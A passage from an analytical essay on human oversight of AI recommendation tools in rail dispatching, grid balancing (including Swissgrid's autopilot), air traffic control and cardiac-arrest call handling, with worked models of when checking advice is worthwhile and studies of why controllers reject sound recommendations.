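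ADA-PMB is outside the safety-critical category for a similar reason. The signaller and the interlocking check every movement that it suggests.

### Grid assistants still under test

Tools for rerouting power, such as GridOptions and the search tool that Westerbeck and colleagues describe, still leave the choice of plan to operators.

The EU research project AI4REALNET runs from October 2023 to March 2027 on a budget of about €4 million, and the grid operators RTE and TenneT are among the organisations involved. In *AINETUS*, Bessa argues for AI assistants because conventional tools can be too slow for some real-time decisions, such as rerouting power, and because operators have to piece information together from many separate screens.

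The project's software shows the state of the network, warnings and AI suggestions on one screen, where an operator can adopt a suggestion. Another component is designed to predict when the AI is about to fail. To be useful, its warnings would need to identify which recommendations an operator should check more closely, and come early enough to leave time for checking. Bessa's team planned to combine the components on a computer at RTE in April 2026.

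CORDIS lists three arrangements that the project studies: people in full control, people and AI learning from each other, and AI in full control. The researchers have drawn up 12 scenarios and 62 measures for comparing systems, including users' trust and workload as well as technical performance. The tests use Grid2Op, Flatland and an air traffic simulator called BlueSky. In these tests, "full control" means control of simulated networks, and real air traffic controllers still make their own decisions.

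### Swissgrid's autopilot

At Swissgrid, the Swiss TSO, software has taken over the job of predicting the size of imbalances between supply and demand and choosing the cheapest market in which to cover them. Supply and demand must match at all times to keep the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. When a weather forecast is wrong or a power station changes its output, Swissgrid activates control energy, also known as balancing energy, to make up the difference. The operators who used to do this job had the necessary data but often no time to analyse it, according to Steiner in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*.

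The software, called the Optimizer, grew out of several master's theses. At first it only gave advice, and operators were sceptical. They had been activating control energy for decades, and wondered "why should a machine suddenly be able to do it better?" They hardly used it, partly because it took too much time, even though it was meant to help people who were short of time.

Swissgrid brought interns into the control room to help, and use of the AI tool rose. Steiner does not say whether the interns only operated the tool or also judged its advice. If they judged it, they were poorly suited to do so, because they lacked the operators' experience and had little reason to reject a recommendation when their task was to get the tool used more often.

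The teams involved later agreed to "simply give it a try", with support from management, and shared the goal of making the usage rate as high as possible. That goal is understandable for a neglected tool, but the usage rate is a poor measure of good decisions because it rises when operators accept bad advice and falls when they rightly override it.

Between January and May 2025, the company turned the advisory tool into an autopilot. It now forecasts how much control energy the grid will need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them without operator approval. Operators keep an overview of the grid and regularly review the results. The change ended the problem of low usage, but this does not show that it convinced any sceptics, because the software no longer needed anyone to accept its advice.

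Steiner is a communication manager at Swissgrid, so this is the company's own account of its success. He gives no figures for money saved, forecasting errors or how often operators intervened. He says the Optimizer is AI but does not name the method, so it could be machine learning, conventional optimisation or a mixture. He describes it both as in productive operation and as having been a "pilot application". His account is good evidence that the software activates energy by itself, but weak evidence that it does this better than the operators did. It contains no evidence of how often they catch its mistakes.

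### Overseeing energy that is already flowing

While the Optimizer only gave advice, an operator could reject a bad recommendation before it had any effect. An operator who spots a mistake when reviewing results can at most correct what happens next, because the energy has already flowed and Swissgrid owes money for it.

How easily the operator spots a mistake depends on what kind it is. In an invented example, the grid will be 200 megawatts short for 15 minutes, which comes to 50 megawatt-hours. Three power stations each offer 100 megawatts, at €80, €90 and €150 per megawatt-hour. The autopilot should take the two cheapest offers, which cost €2,000 and €2,250, for a total of €4,250.

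If the forecast is wrong and the real shortage is only 100 megawatts, the autopilot will activate twice as much energy as the grid needs. The 100-megawatt surplus will show up in the measurements, so an operator watching the balance has a good chance of noticing it and can reduce the next activation.

Suppose the forecast is right but a data fault hides the €90 offer. The autopilot takes the €150 offer instead, and the total rises to €5,750. The grid still receives the energy it needs and the frequency stays at 50 hertz, so nothing looks wrong to an operator watching the balance. To catch the error, somebody has to compare the activated offers with all the available ones. Similar questions arise in Britain, where the Open Balancing Platform helps choose among offers.

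Keeping an overview of the grid therefore protects the power supply better than it protects the customers who pay for it. A review that covered both would need the forecast, the actual imbalance and the list of rejected offers for each activation, as well as someone with the authority to change the software's settings or switch it off. Steiner mentions regular checks but doesn't say what the operators compare or what they can do when they find an error.

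They may also have to take the job back if the autopilot fails. Richta warns that railways become more dependent on intelligent systems as those systems spread, and recommends considering whether to keep a fallback that works without AI, along with staff qualified to use it. The same applies to power grids. Swissgrid's operators were too busy to analyse all the data even when they activated control energy themselves every day. After months of leaving that task to the autopilot, they would have to do it with less recent practice, possibly when the grid was already in trouble.

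## When can a controller check a recommendation in time?

A controller can check a recommendation only if they have enough time before the decision is due, information that did not come from the tool, the skill to judge the advice, and the power to do something else if it is bad.

In the earlier case, a tool recommends letting a fast train with engine trouble past a slow one. The dispatcher has heard the driver's report, knows what engine trouble does to a train on the next hill, and has two minutes to act. A trainee might hear the same report and not see why it matters. If the signaller answers the telephone, the dispatcher can still change what happens. If the signaller has already set the route, the dispatcher may be right about the hill but unable to act on it.

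Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people oversee any kind of AI system effectively if and only if they have causal power (they can make a real difference), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation and their options), self-control (they can decide on an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (they want to do the job properly).

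"Causal power" means the same as the power to act. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options" from it, such as a stop button that does not work. If a grid operator receives advice after the Last Time To Decide, rejecting it is also a pseudo-option, because no other remedy would take effect before the line overloads.

Epistemic access includes both information and skill. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because it mainly makes people more likely to meet the four conditions. Separating information from skill is useful in a control room because a dispatcher who lacks information needs a telephone call, while one who lacks skill needs training. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that can undermine knowledge and, in extreme cases, the power to act. It should be a separate condition here because it changes from minute to minute, so a dispatcher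 with the same screens and authority may be able to check a proposal at 11:00 but not at 17:30.

The published account adds self-control and intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a job overseeing self-driving vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Reviewing the decisions of an autopilot like Swissgrid's could become just as uneventful. Operators can also have the wrong intentions without any bad will, for instance if they share a goal of raising the tool's usage rate, as Swissgrid's teams did.

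Sterz and colleagues say that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. On that view, a controller who lacked the time or means to check a recommendation is not responsible for the result, even after pressing "accept". People seem to feel the same way. In a drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between their actions and the crash than participants who had one.

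*Keeping an Eye on AI* divides the knowledge condition further. The information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. In the paper's air traffic control example, the controller can accept a recommendation, adjust it, override it, switch the function off, or ask a pilot or supervisor to verify it. Asking a pilot or supervisor is a good way to get information from outside the tool, but it takes time.

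### Testing a plan is easier than finding one

A controller can usually check a recommendation without repeating all of the tool's work. Twenty pairs of trains competing for track can run in over a million orders, but testing one proposed order means looking at only 20 pairs. A dispatcher can do this by projecting the train graph forward, a chart of distance against time on which each train is a line. If two lines cross where there is only one track, the plan fails.

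Grid operators can also test a plan more easily than they can find the best one. Westerbeck and colleagues note that finding the best switching plan is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. Testing a plan takes one power-flow calculation for the rearranged grid and one more for each listed failure. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes how operators might work with an AI assistant. The operator receives a recommendation with its predicted effect and a confidence level, and can accept it, ask for an explanation, or look for another action by trying alternatives in power-flow software.

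The tool has to leave time for human review. Planners in Germany typically take about 45 minutes to work out switching plans by hand, and those in Belgium aim for less than 30. Westerbeck and colleagues allow their search tool 15 minutes, which leaves roughly 30 minutes for review in Germany and 15 in Belgium. Any studies that the tool skips must also fit into that time. These figures are for planning, and an operator dealing with a sudden fault may have much less time.

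A test shows whether a plan works, but to find out whether a better one exists, the controller has to search again or at least test an alternative of their own. In the earlier example of the hidden €90 offer, the more expensive choice would have passed every test of the grid's stability.

### When the test uses the same wrong data

A power-flow run can also repeat the tool's mistake if both use the same faulty data. Tjhay and colleagues write that missing or wrong data can be common in real grids. They cite earlier work in which state estimation could not detect changes of up to 10% in the measurements.

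Suppose a line has a limit of 1,000 megawatts, and a proposed switching plan would actually load it to 1,050. The state estimate is 8% too low, so the tool calculates 966 and recommends the plan. A careful operator runs a separate power-flow calculation from the same state estimate and also gets 966. The matching result makes the operator more confident, but it repeats the same error. Similarly, a dispatcher who projects the train graph forward using the tool's running times will miss the engine trouble.

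How easily an operator can catch a data fault depends on where it lies. Tjhay and colleagues wrote programs that corrupt the data going into a learned grid adviser while leaving the simulated grid itself unchanged. One imitates ordinary faults by setting a reading to zero or multiplying it by a random factor, for half an hour on average. If a fault like this affects only the tool's input, an operator who tests the advice with the control room's own data has a good chance of catching it. If the fault is in the state estimator, the operator needs a source outside it, such as a neighbouring operator's reading for a shared line or a field crew's report of which way a switch is set. Large faults are also easier to notice, since a zero on a busy line looks odd, whereas a reading that is 8% low looks normal.

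### A neural-network adviser in a replica control room

A quick test does little to help if the controller first has to spend minutes working out what the advice means. This happened in a pilot at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, described in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022). The pilot tested ACAT, a neural network-based tool that proposes remedies for the dangers that contingency analysis finds.

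The experiment had a single participant. He worked in a replica control room on a simulated grid with 118 nodes. After a training session, he went through seven scenarios, each with and without ACAT. One console represented the live grid, and he could try out his plans on another first. The operations manual gave him 15 minutes to correct the most serious problems and 30 minutes for some others.

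The researchers recorded how long he took, how much he changed on the grid, and how far any equipment was still outside its limits at the end. They also interviewed him and measured the variation in his heartbeat, which falls as mental workload rises. After each run he rated his workload and his trust in ACAT, or in the written procedures if he had worked without it.

He reported that interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than solving the problem without it. ACAT identified places by number, but operators know substations by name, so he had to translate. It recommended cutting off customers too often, and he finished every scenario without cutting off any. It also never suggested two common remedies, switching a line and starting an idle power station.

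The recorded times only partly support him. He was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and faster in three, and in one of those three he remembered the answer. A statistical test found no significant effect of ACAT on his times. His heartbeat suggested a higher workload with ACAT in at least three scenarios, but his own ratings showed very little difference overall. In five of the seven scenarios, he trusted ACAT less than the written procedures on every measure.

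In one medium-difficulty scenario, he made extra checks of ACAT's advice and took nearly twice as long as on his first attempt without it, but he changed the grid only about half as much. The advice may have been good and worth the time, but he had already solved the same problem without ACAT, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

In the hardest scenario, when the simulated grid was closest to a blackout, the contingency analysis program failed to reach an answer. The controller had only the written procedures and, in the run with ACAT, advice that he could not independently test in the usual way.

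In another run, he tested a plan that cleared every violation, but then left out one step on the live console because he was confident that it was unnecessary. He had not checked this shortened plan. It left violations that were, by the researchers' score, worse than those in his run without ACAT.

The pilot had only one participant, so it can't show how often any of this happens. ACAT was also an early prototype trained for one fixed grid layout, and the participant had little experience of the tool, the simulated grid or the procedures. But the pilot shows that checking advice can take longer than working without it. An expert often recognises a problem and knows the remedy, so the tool saves little searching, and its advice still takes time to read. Checking is more likely to be worth the effort when the controller has no ready answer.

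### Sixty recommendations an hour

As an invented example, suppose a tool makes 60 recommendations an hour and each check takes 45 seconds: 10 to read the advice, 15 to find the trains on the main display, and 20 to judge the proposal. Checking everything takes 45 minutes of every hour, which leaves 15 for radio messages, telephone calls and any problems the tool missed. If the controller accepts half the proposals and each of those needs a 30-second call to a signaller, these calls alone take up the remaining 15 minutes.

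Recommendations also arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random, averaging one a minute, and each check takes 45 seconds, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 68 seconds before the controller can start a check, even if the controller does nothing else. If each check takes 54 seconds, the average wait rises to about four minutes. Real conflicts tend to bunch together even more than random arrivals, because one late train delays others. For aircraft as close as the two in the earlier head-on example, even an immediate 45-second check would be too slow.

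People may try to check everything even when they don't have time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave four groups of three people 20 minutes to review a language model's marking of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. The participants, who had backgrounds in psychology or computer science, often went through every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that focused on the AI's weaknesses or borderline cases. Marking is much calmer work than dispatching, but controllers who receive more advice than they can check will also have to choose what to check.

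### When does checking do more good than harm?

A check may not be worthwhile even when the controller has enough time for it. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective when it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Controllers who review advice will catch some errors but will also reject some sound advice, so checking can improve or worsen outcomes.

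Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of those errors that the controller catches, and f the share of sound recommendations that the controller wrongly rejects. Following a wrong recommendation costs Ce, and rejecting a sound one costs Cf. On average, checking pays if

e·h·Ce > (1 − e)·f·Cf + the cost of checking.

In a hypothetical case, a controller catches half the errors (h = 0.5) and rejects a tenth of the sound advice (f = 0.1). An undetected error causes 20 minutes of delay, and a needless rejection causes 1 minute.

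If 5% of the advice is wrong, checking gains 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.5 minutes per recommendation and loses 0.95 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.095 minutes. Over 1,000 recommendations, the controller saves 500 minutes by catching 25 of the 50 errors and loses 95 minutes by rejecting sound proposals. If only 0.5% of the advice is wrong, the gain falls to 0.05 minutes per recommendation and the loss is 0.0995. The controller now catches two or three errors per 1,000 recommendations but still rejects almost 100 sound proposals. Because the tool has improved, the same controller, working just as carefully, now loses more time than they save. Checking breaks even when about 1% of the advice is wrong, before counting the time spent on checking itself.

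*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. Under this rule, an item is worth reviewing when the chance that it is right is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the error rate that remains after review, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. If 3% of reviewed items are still wrong, and an error costs 20 times as much as a review, only items with less than a 92% chance of being right are worth reviewing. The threshold depends on the loss, so a single confidence threshold will not suit every decision. In a control room, a proposal that could disrupt the evening peak deserves a check even at a confidence level high enough to accept a proposal about one freight train without one.

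The inequality for controllers assumes that whenever they reject wrong advice, they replace it with the right action. If only six in ten of their replacements are right and the others are as bad as the original advice, the gain at a 5% error share falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Some replacements could be worse than the advice. The inequality also assumes that the controller catches errors in time, and in this simple form it treats all errors as equally serious. It doesn't account for errors that cluster. For example, a switch recorded in the wrong position can spoil every recommendation for an hour, and a controller who misses the mistake once will probably miss it again.

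Another assumption is that h stays the same when e changes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In one experiment, 30% of drafts contained errors, and a reviewer who was told the rate was 3% looked less and let more errors through. The reviewers were AI models, so this is only weak evidence about people, but Sterz and colleagues describe a human equivalent, "learned carelessness", which sets in after a system has worked well for some time. Suppose a tool improves until only 2% of its advice is wrong. If h is still 0.5, checking gains 0.2 and loses 0.098. If the controller relaxes and h drops to 0.2, the gain falls to 0.08, which is less than the loss, so checking is no longer worthwhile.

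Measuring h and f in a real control room is hard. Staff around Frankfurt did not follow about 30% of the German tool's recommendations. Even if all of these were deliberate rejections, that would show only that e·h + (1 − e)·f = 0.3, which is one equation with three unknowns. Finding h and f would also require establishing which recommendations were wrong. Published experiments are a weak substitute. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured how often people accept wrong AI advice or reject correct advice, and 20 of them used novices.

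### How suspicious should a controller be?

A controller who becomes more suspicious will catch more errors but also reject more sound advice. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing this with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily they report an error on a given amount of evidence.

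The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The controller in the example has d′ = 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28. In the table, d′ stays fixed and only the controller's readiness to reject advice varies. The last two columns give the minutes saved per 1,000 recommendations, before subtracting the time spent checking.

| The controller rejects advice | Errors caught (h) | Sound advice rejected (f) | Saved if 5% is wrong | Saved if 0.5% is wrong |
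|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on strong evidence | 20% | 1.7% | 184 | 3 |
| As in the example | 50% | 10% | 405 | −50 |
| On slight suspicion | 80% | 33% | 487 | −248 |

The more often advice is wrong, the less evidence a controller needs to justify rejecting it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold. By that formula, the controller in this example should reject advice if the evidence is at least (1 − e)/e × Cf/Ce times as likely when the advice is wrong as when it is sound. The threshold is 0.95 when 5% of the advice is wrong and about 10 when 0.5% is. A driver's report of engine trouble might meet the higher threshold, but a vague feeling that the order looks odd would not.

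Even with the best threshold, checking saves only about 5 minutes of delay per 1,000 recommendations when 0.5% of them are wrong. At 45 seconds each, 1,000 checks take 12.5 hours.

Improving the controller's ability to tell wrong advice from sound advice would help far more than adjusting the threshold for rejecting it. Suppose independent data lets the controller catch half the errors while rejecting only 1% of the sound advice. Checking would then save 50 minutes and lose 10, even with the better tool. Training and better displays could have a similar effect.

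The number of mistakes a controller makes is a poor measure of oversight, because some mistakes lose more time than others. Suppose two controllers each receive 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. One misses 30 errors and rejects 20 sound proposals. The other misses 10 errors and rejects 40 sound proposals. Both make 50 mistakes, but the first controller's mistakes lose 620 minutes and the second's lose 240. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the design of an AI tool can produce this kind of difference without changing overall performance, and reports that subject expertise does not make people immune.

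### Rare disasters and limited time

The example treats a missed error as a 20-minute delay. This is reasonable for most bad advice on a railway, but on a power grid or in air traffic control, a few errors could do thousands of times more harm than the rest.

Suppose 0.5% of the advice is wrong, and one error in 1,000 costs 100,000 instead of 20. Such a costly error occurs only once in 200,000 recommendations, but it raises the average cost of an error to about 120. The gain from checking therefore rises from 0.05 to 0.3, which is three times the loss, so checking becomes worthwhile.

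That result assumes the controller also catches half of the disastrous recommendations. They might catch fewer, because a disastrous recommendation may involve an unfamiliar situation or data that is wrong on every screen. If they catch one in ten, checking only just breaks even. At 60 recommendations an hour, a controller would see a disastrous one about once in two years of full-time work, so they would get almost no practice and their employer would have few cases from which to estimate h. Rejecting sound advice can also be disastrous, for instance if a grid operator turns down the only remedy that would have kept the grid within the N-1 rule. Cf would then also include a rare, enormous loss.

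Controllers who cannot check everything should therefore prioritise recommendations rather than check them in order of arrival. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of environmental AI, shows that limited review time should go to the cases with the largest expected benefit, which is the chance of an error times the loss it would cause, minus the burden of the review. Ignoring that burden, a recommendation with a 10% chance of being wrong and a potential loss of 5 scores 0.5, while one with a 1% chance and a potential loss of 200 scores 2. The second should be checked first, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

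The ranking depends on those estimates being accurate. A learned policy that is overconfident in unfamiliar situations would put its most doubtful advice at the bottom of the list. The ranking also has to leave out any proposal whose deadline will pass before the controller can finish checking it. The control room needs to decide in advance whether to follow the tool unchecked in those cases or fall back on a simple rule, such as "first come, first served".

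## Why do controllers reject sound advice?

Once the tool is good enough, a controller who rejects a tenth of its sound advice can lose more time than they save by catching its errors. Studies of railway signallers, air traffic controllers and emergency dispatchers suggest several reasons for rejecting sound advice, and these reasons call for different remedies. For example, a signaller who cannot tell what the software is about to do needs more information, while an air traffic controller who already has an equally good plan may not need any help.

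The studies also differ in how well they can show that the advice was sound. In a Danish trial, a medical register later confirmed which patients had suffered a cardiac arrest. In the air traffic experiments, the researchers knew that the advice would keep the aircraft apart. The study of British signallers recorded who intervened and how often, but nobody checked whether the interventions were needed, so it can't show who was wrong to intervene.

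### Signallers who cannot see the next route

Automatic Route Setting (ARS) is rule-based software that has run parts of the British railway for decades. It uses the timetable to set a route for each approaching train, and it decides the order of late trains. On a normal day it can handle every timetabled train. It does not show which route it will set next. A signaller who wants a different result can switch ARS off, block it on one stretch of track, or set the route before ARS does. Signallers rarely switch it off except in extreme disruption, but they often use the other two methods.

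Researchers watched signallers at eight workstations in four British signalling centres. They visited each workstation three times, always from 4:30 to 6 p.m., and noted every five seconds what the signaller was doing. The 24 sessions covered 21 signallers, all with at least five years' experience of automatic route setting (ARS). On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time just monitoring the screens and 9% intervening, or about eight minutes out of 90. Another 22% was quiet time, such as chatting or reading a newspaper. Most of the rest went on planning and on talking to colleagues about the trains.

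Sessions varied widely around these averages. Intervention took up 1% of one session and 19% of another, and monitoring ranged from 16% to 73%. Signallers at the same workstation behaved very differently with almost the same trains. The researchers concluded that the person mattered more than the workload, which is probably part of the explanation. But one signaller intervened far more on one day than on another at the same workstation, although trains were running smoothly on both days. Three sessions per workstation are too few to tell differences between people from differences between days.

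Each signaller also rated 19 statements about ARS. They all agreed it performed well in normal conditions, but they had little confidence in it during disruption, and most thought it less competent than themselves. The researchers compared the eight signallers who intervened least for their workstation with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least were more likely to say they understood how ARS works and why it makes its decisions, and they trusted it more and found it more predictable. The groups did not differ in how competent they thought ARS was, although competence had mattered a great deal in earlier laboratory experiments.

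This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers made 57 comparisons, testing high and low groups on 19 statements for each of three activities. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of these would look significant by chance, and the researchers found nine. But the answers are not independent. Someone who likes ARS will tend to rate it well on everything, so a few unusual people could produce several differences at once. Seven of the nine differences concerned intervention, and none of those would remain significant after a standard correction for even 19 comparisons.

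The cause is also uncertain. Signallers who understand ARS may be more willing to leave it alone, but those who leave it alone also see it work, and may come to feel that they understand it. Signallers who always set the route first never find out what ARS would have done, so they can hold a poor opinion of it for years without testing it. The questionnaire measured how well signallers thought they understood ARS, which may differ from how well they could predict it.

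Even so, a lack of information could lead to needless interventions. Suppose a signaller thinks there is a 90% chance that ARS will correctly send an express first, and a 10% chance that it will send a slow train first and delay the express by five minutes. Setting the route by hand takes about eight seconds, the average for such interventions in the study, and saves an expected 30 seconds of delay. Stepping in is therefore reasonable, although nine times out of ten the signaller only does what ARS was about to do. If ARS showed its next move, the signaller would need to step in only one time in ten.

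The researchers went too far in classing all these interventions as disuse, because some may have prevented delays. A count of interventions does not show which ones were justified. The same is true of a grid operator's skip rate, which is the share of energy volume for which the operator passed over a cheaper usable offer.

### When sound advice is too much work

In *Impact of Automation*, the same group (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson) used a simulator to test how much ARS helps. Six signallers from a London signal box each ran the same half-hour of traffic three times, once by hand, once with ARS and once with "auto-routes", a simpler tool that sends every train along a fixed path until the signaller changes it. After 15 minutes, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. The signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale, and the simulator scored the results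 against the timetable.

| Method | Timetable score | Workload before the closure | Workload after the closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75.2% | 4.40 | 5.52 |
| Auto-routes | 81.8% | 3.31 | 4.37 |
| ARS | 84.8% | 1.77 | 3.69 |

ARS had the best average score and the lowest workload, even after the closure. But the workload with ARS doubled when the platform closed, a much steeper rise than with the other methods. Signallers had to route trains around the platform and stop ARS from sending any there. They did this with reminders, electronic markers that prevent the use of a signal or a piece of track. Reminders are meant as safety devices, but signallers also use them to steer ARS. In the experiment, they used reminders nearly five times as much with ARS as with auto-routes.

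The simulator gave the signaller and the software one joint score, so it could not show how well ARS would have done without this steering. It also could not score the disrupted period separately. Two of the six signallers did better with auto-routes than with ARS, and the average difference between those two methods could be due to chance. The low score for working by hand may also reflect the time it takes to set routes rather than worse decisions.

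The workload figures still show that software can take the most attention when the controller has the least to spare. The German dispatchers and Swissgrid operators who left advice unused for lack of time were in a similar position. If a sound recommendation would save one minute of delay but takes two minutes to arrange, a dispatcher with three other conflicts to resolve may be right to ignore it.

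### Controllers who turned down their own solutions

Air traffic controllers sometimes reject their own solutions when these are presented as a computer's advice. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) describes a simulator experiment with 16 professional controllers, part of a project called MUFASA. The researchers recorded how each controller resolved conflicts between aircraft, then disguised replays of those solutions as advice from a computer. Controllers accepted advice that matched their own strategy more often than other advice, and responded to it faster. Yet they rejected 61 of the 256 replays (23.8%), according to *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's summary of the follow-up project.

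In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined whether controllers might reject advice because they are inconsistent, dislike advice from any source, or do not understand the advice from the display. They studied 14 Swedish air traffic controllers, five experienced and nine in training. In the first week, each controller resolved the same conflict four times without help. Two aircraft were crossing at right angles at the same height, and the researchers mixed in other scenarios so that nobody would recognise the repeats. In the third week, the controllers received advice based either on their own style or on a colleague's different but workable one.

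How consistent the 14 controllers were depends on what counts as the same solution. Ten gave the same solution all four times by at least one of the researchers' four definitions. But only six always moved the same aircraft, and three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Seven always had aircraft A pass behind aircraft B. When the researchers later asked the controllers what they preferred, none chose that solution, and four wanted B to pass behind A. So it is hard to say what a controller's "own" solution is, even for a conflict between just two aircraft.

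A little inconsistency in controllers' own choices could produce a lot of rejections, though it is probably only part of the explanation. Suppose there are two equally safe solutions, and a controller picks their favourite six times out of seven. The chance that two separate choices differ is 2 × 6/7 × 1/7, or about 24%, which is close to the MUFASA figure. But this would explain all the rejections only if controllers refused every plan except the one they would have chosen at that moment, and the trainees in the follow-up accepted two-thirds of the advice based on a colleague's style.

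In the follow-up, the five experienced controllers were told before one session that the advice came from a human controller, and before another that it came from automation. They rejected only one of 20 recommendations, too few to show much about prejudice against software. They rated the supposedly human advice as safer and more like their own solutions, although the advice was the same. This suggests a slight preference for human advice, but not one strong enough to make them reject the software's.

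Some participants also accepted advice they disagreed with. The researchers had told everyone that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, so they had little reason to refuse it. One wrote that they "had no reason to distrust" the advice. A high acceptance rate under these conditions is a poor guide to what controllers would do at work, where no one can promise that the advice is safe.

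The nine trainees tried two versions of the display. One showed which headings were safe at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed the safe headings for all its possible speeds at once. Most trainees found the second version easier to understand, but they accepted advice equally often with both. Of the 36 recommendations, they accepted 26. These included 14 of the 18 in their own style and 12 of the 18 in a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

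The 61 rejected replays should not all be counted as failures, because air traffic control often has no single best answer. The shortest path, for example, may leave less room for error or make more work for the next controller. A controller who replaces one safe plan with another that is just as good loses only the time spent reading the advice and replacing it. That loss matters when the aircraft are already close, but otherwise the controller has done nothing wrong.

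### A safe distance that the controller would not have chosen

MAHALO, a later EU project, repeated the idea with machine learning. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports that 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden took part and analyses data from 32 of them. The project's guidelines, by Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, put the number of participants at 36. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they responded to advice on two of those conflicts, seeing each conflict nine times.

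The advice came in three kinds. Personal advice copied the controller's own habits, and group advice came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers. The "optimised" advice ignored their habits and aimed to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible. It came from a conventional method whose settings a reinforcement learning program had tuned. Controllers could accept the advice, adjust the heading, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its height instead. The Swedish controllers could also reject it completely and move the other aircraft.

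Controllers did not always prefer advice based on their own habits. In one Italian scenario, they agreed more with the optimised advice, but in one Swedish scenario, they liked the optimised advice least. This is probably because the program aimed for different distances between aircraft in the two countries. In Italy it kept them 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles apart, depending on the scenario, while in Sweden it aimed for more than 10 and gave its advice later.

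Controllers generally responded better to advice when its target distance between aircraft was close to the one they normally kept. In one comparison in Italy, controllers whose usual distance was close to the target typically left it unchanged, while the others typically changed it by more than 2.5 nautical miles. Both groups had defensible reasons, since a wide margin gives more protection if a pilot turns late, while a narrow one saves fuel and disturbs other traffic less.

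The researchers also varied how much the software explained. At the lowest level, controllers saw only a line showing the new heading. The next level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the highest also stated the target distance in text. More explanation did not raise acceptance overall, and it sometimes lowered agreement. Westin and colleagues suggest that the explanations let controllers see that the software's target distance was not one they would have chosen.

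This complicates the finding that signallers who said they understood ARS intervened less. A signaller who steps in because ARS might do something odd may intervene less after learning that it won't. An air traffic controller who learns that the software uses a 10-mile gap, when 7 would do, has a new reason to refuse its advice. Explanation can therefore reduce rejections caused by uncertainty but increase those caused by disagreement. An explanation that leads to disagreement has still worked, because the controller is now rejecting the advice for a reason that someone else can examine.

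Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that advice works best when it takes account of the controller's preferences, but they warn against software that only imitates people, because it would also copy people's weaker habits. They recommend that advice arrive before the controller has decided what to do. After that, even an excellent recommendation means more work, because the controller has to compare it with their own plan and perhaps abandon that plan.

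The trials do not prove that distance is the reason controllers reject advice. None of them varied distance on its own, and the optimised advice in Sweden also came later. The researchers split the controllers into groups of seven or nine to explore a pattern they had already noticed in the data. They also had too little data to train a personal model for each controller, so they built the personal advice from patterns in six solutions to each conflict. Most controllers varied their solutions, which may be why some disliked advice meant to match their own style.

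### Four or five false alarms for every cardiac arrest

The best test of whether people act on correct warnings from machine learning was a trial with emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from what the caller says and then explain how to do chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that listens to the call and recalculates the chance of a cardiac arrest every second. If the chance passed a set threshold, the system showed the dispatcher an alert in a randomly chosen half of cases and hid it in the others.

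The trial ran for 16 months. The main analysis covered 654 calls that the software flagged as suspected cardiac arrests and the national register later confirmed.

| Outcome | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

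None of these differences is statistically significant. The software usually identified a suspected cardiac arrest about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised it, but showing dispatchers the alert did not make them faster. They also missed 22 cardiac arrests even though an alert was on the screen.

The trial does not rule out a benefit from the alerts. A standard calculation from these numbers puts the effect on recognition between a loss of about 2 percentage points and a gain of about 7 (95% confidence interval). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these cases, so the largest possible gain was 9.5. That rate was high partly because the analysis covered only calls that the software had flagged, which were probably easier to recognise. Across all calls, dispatchers recognised 77.5% of cardiac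 arrests and the software flagged 85%.

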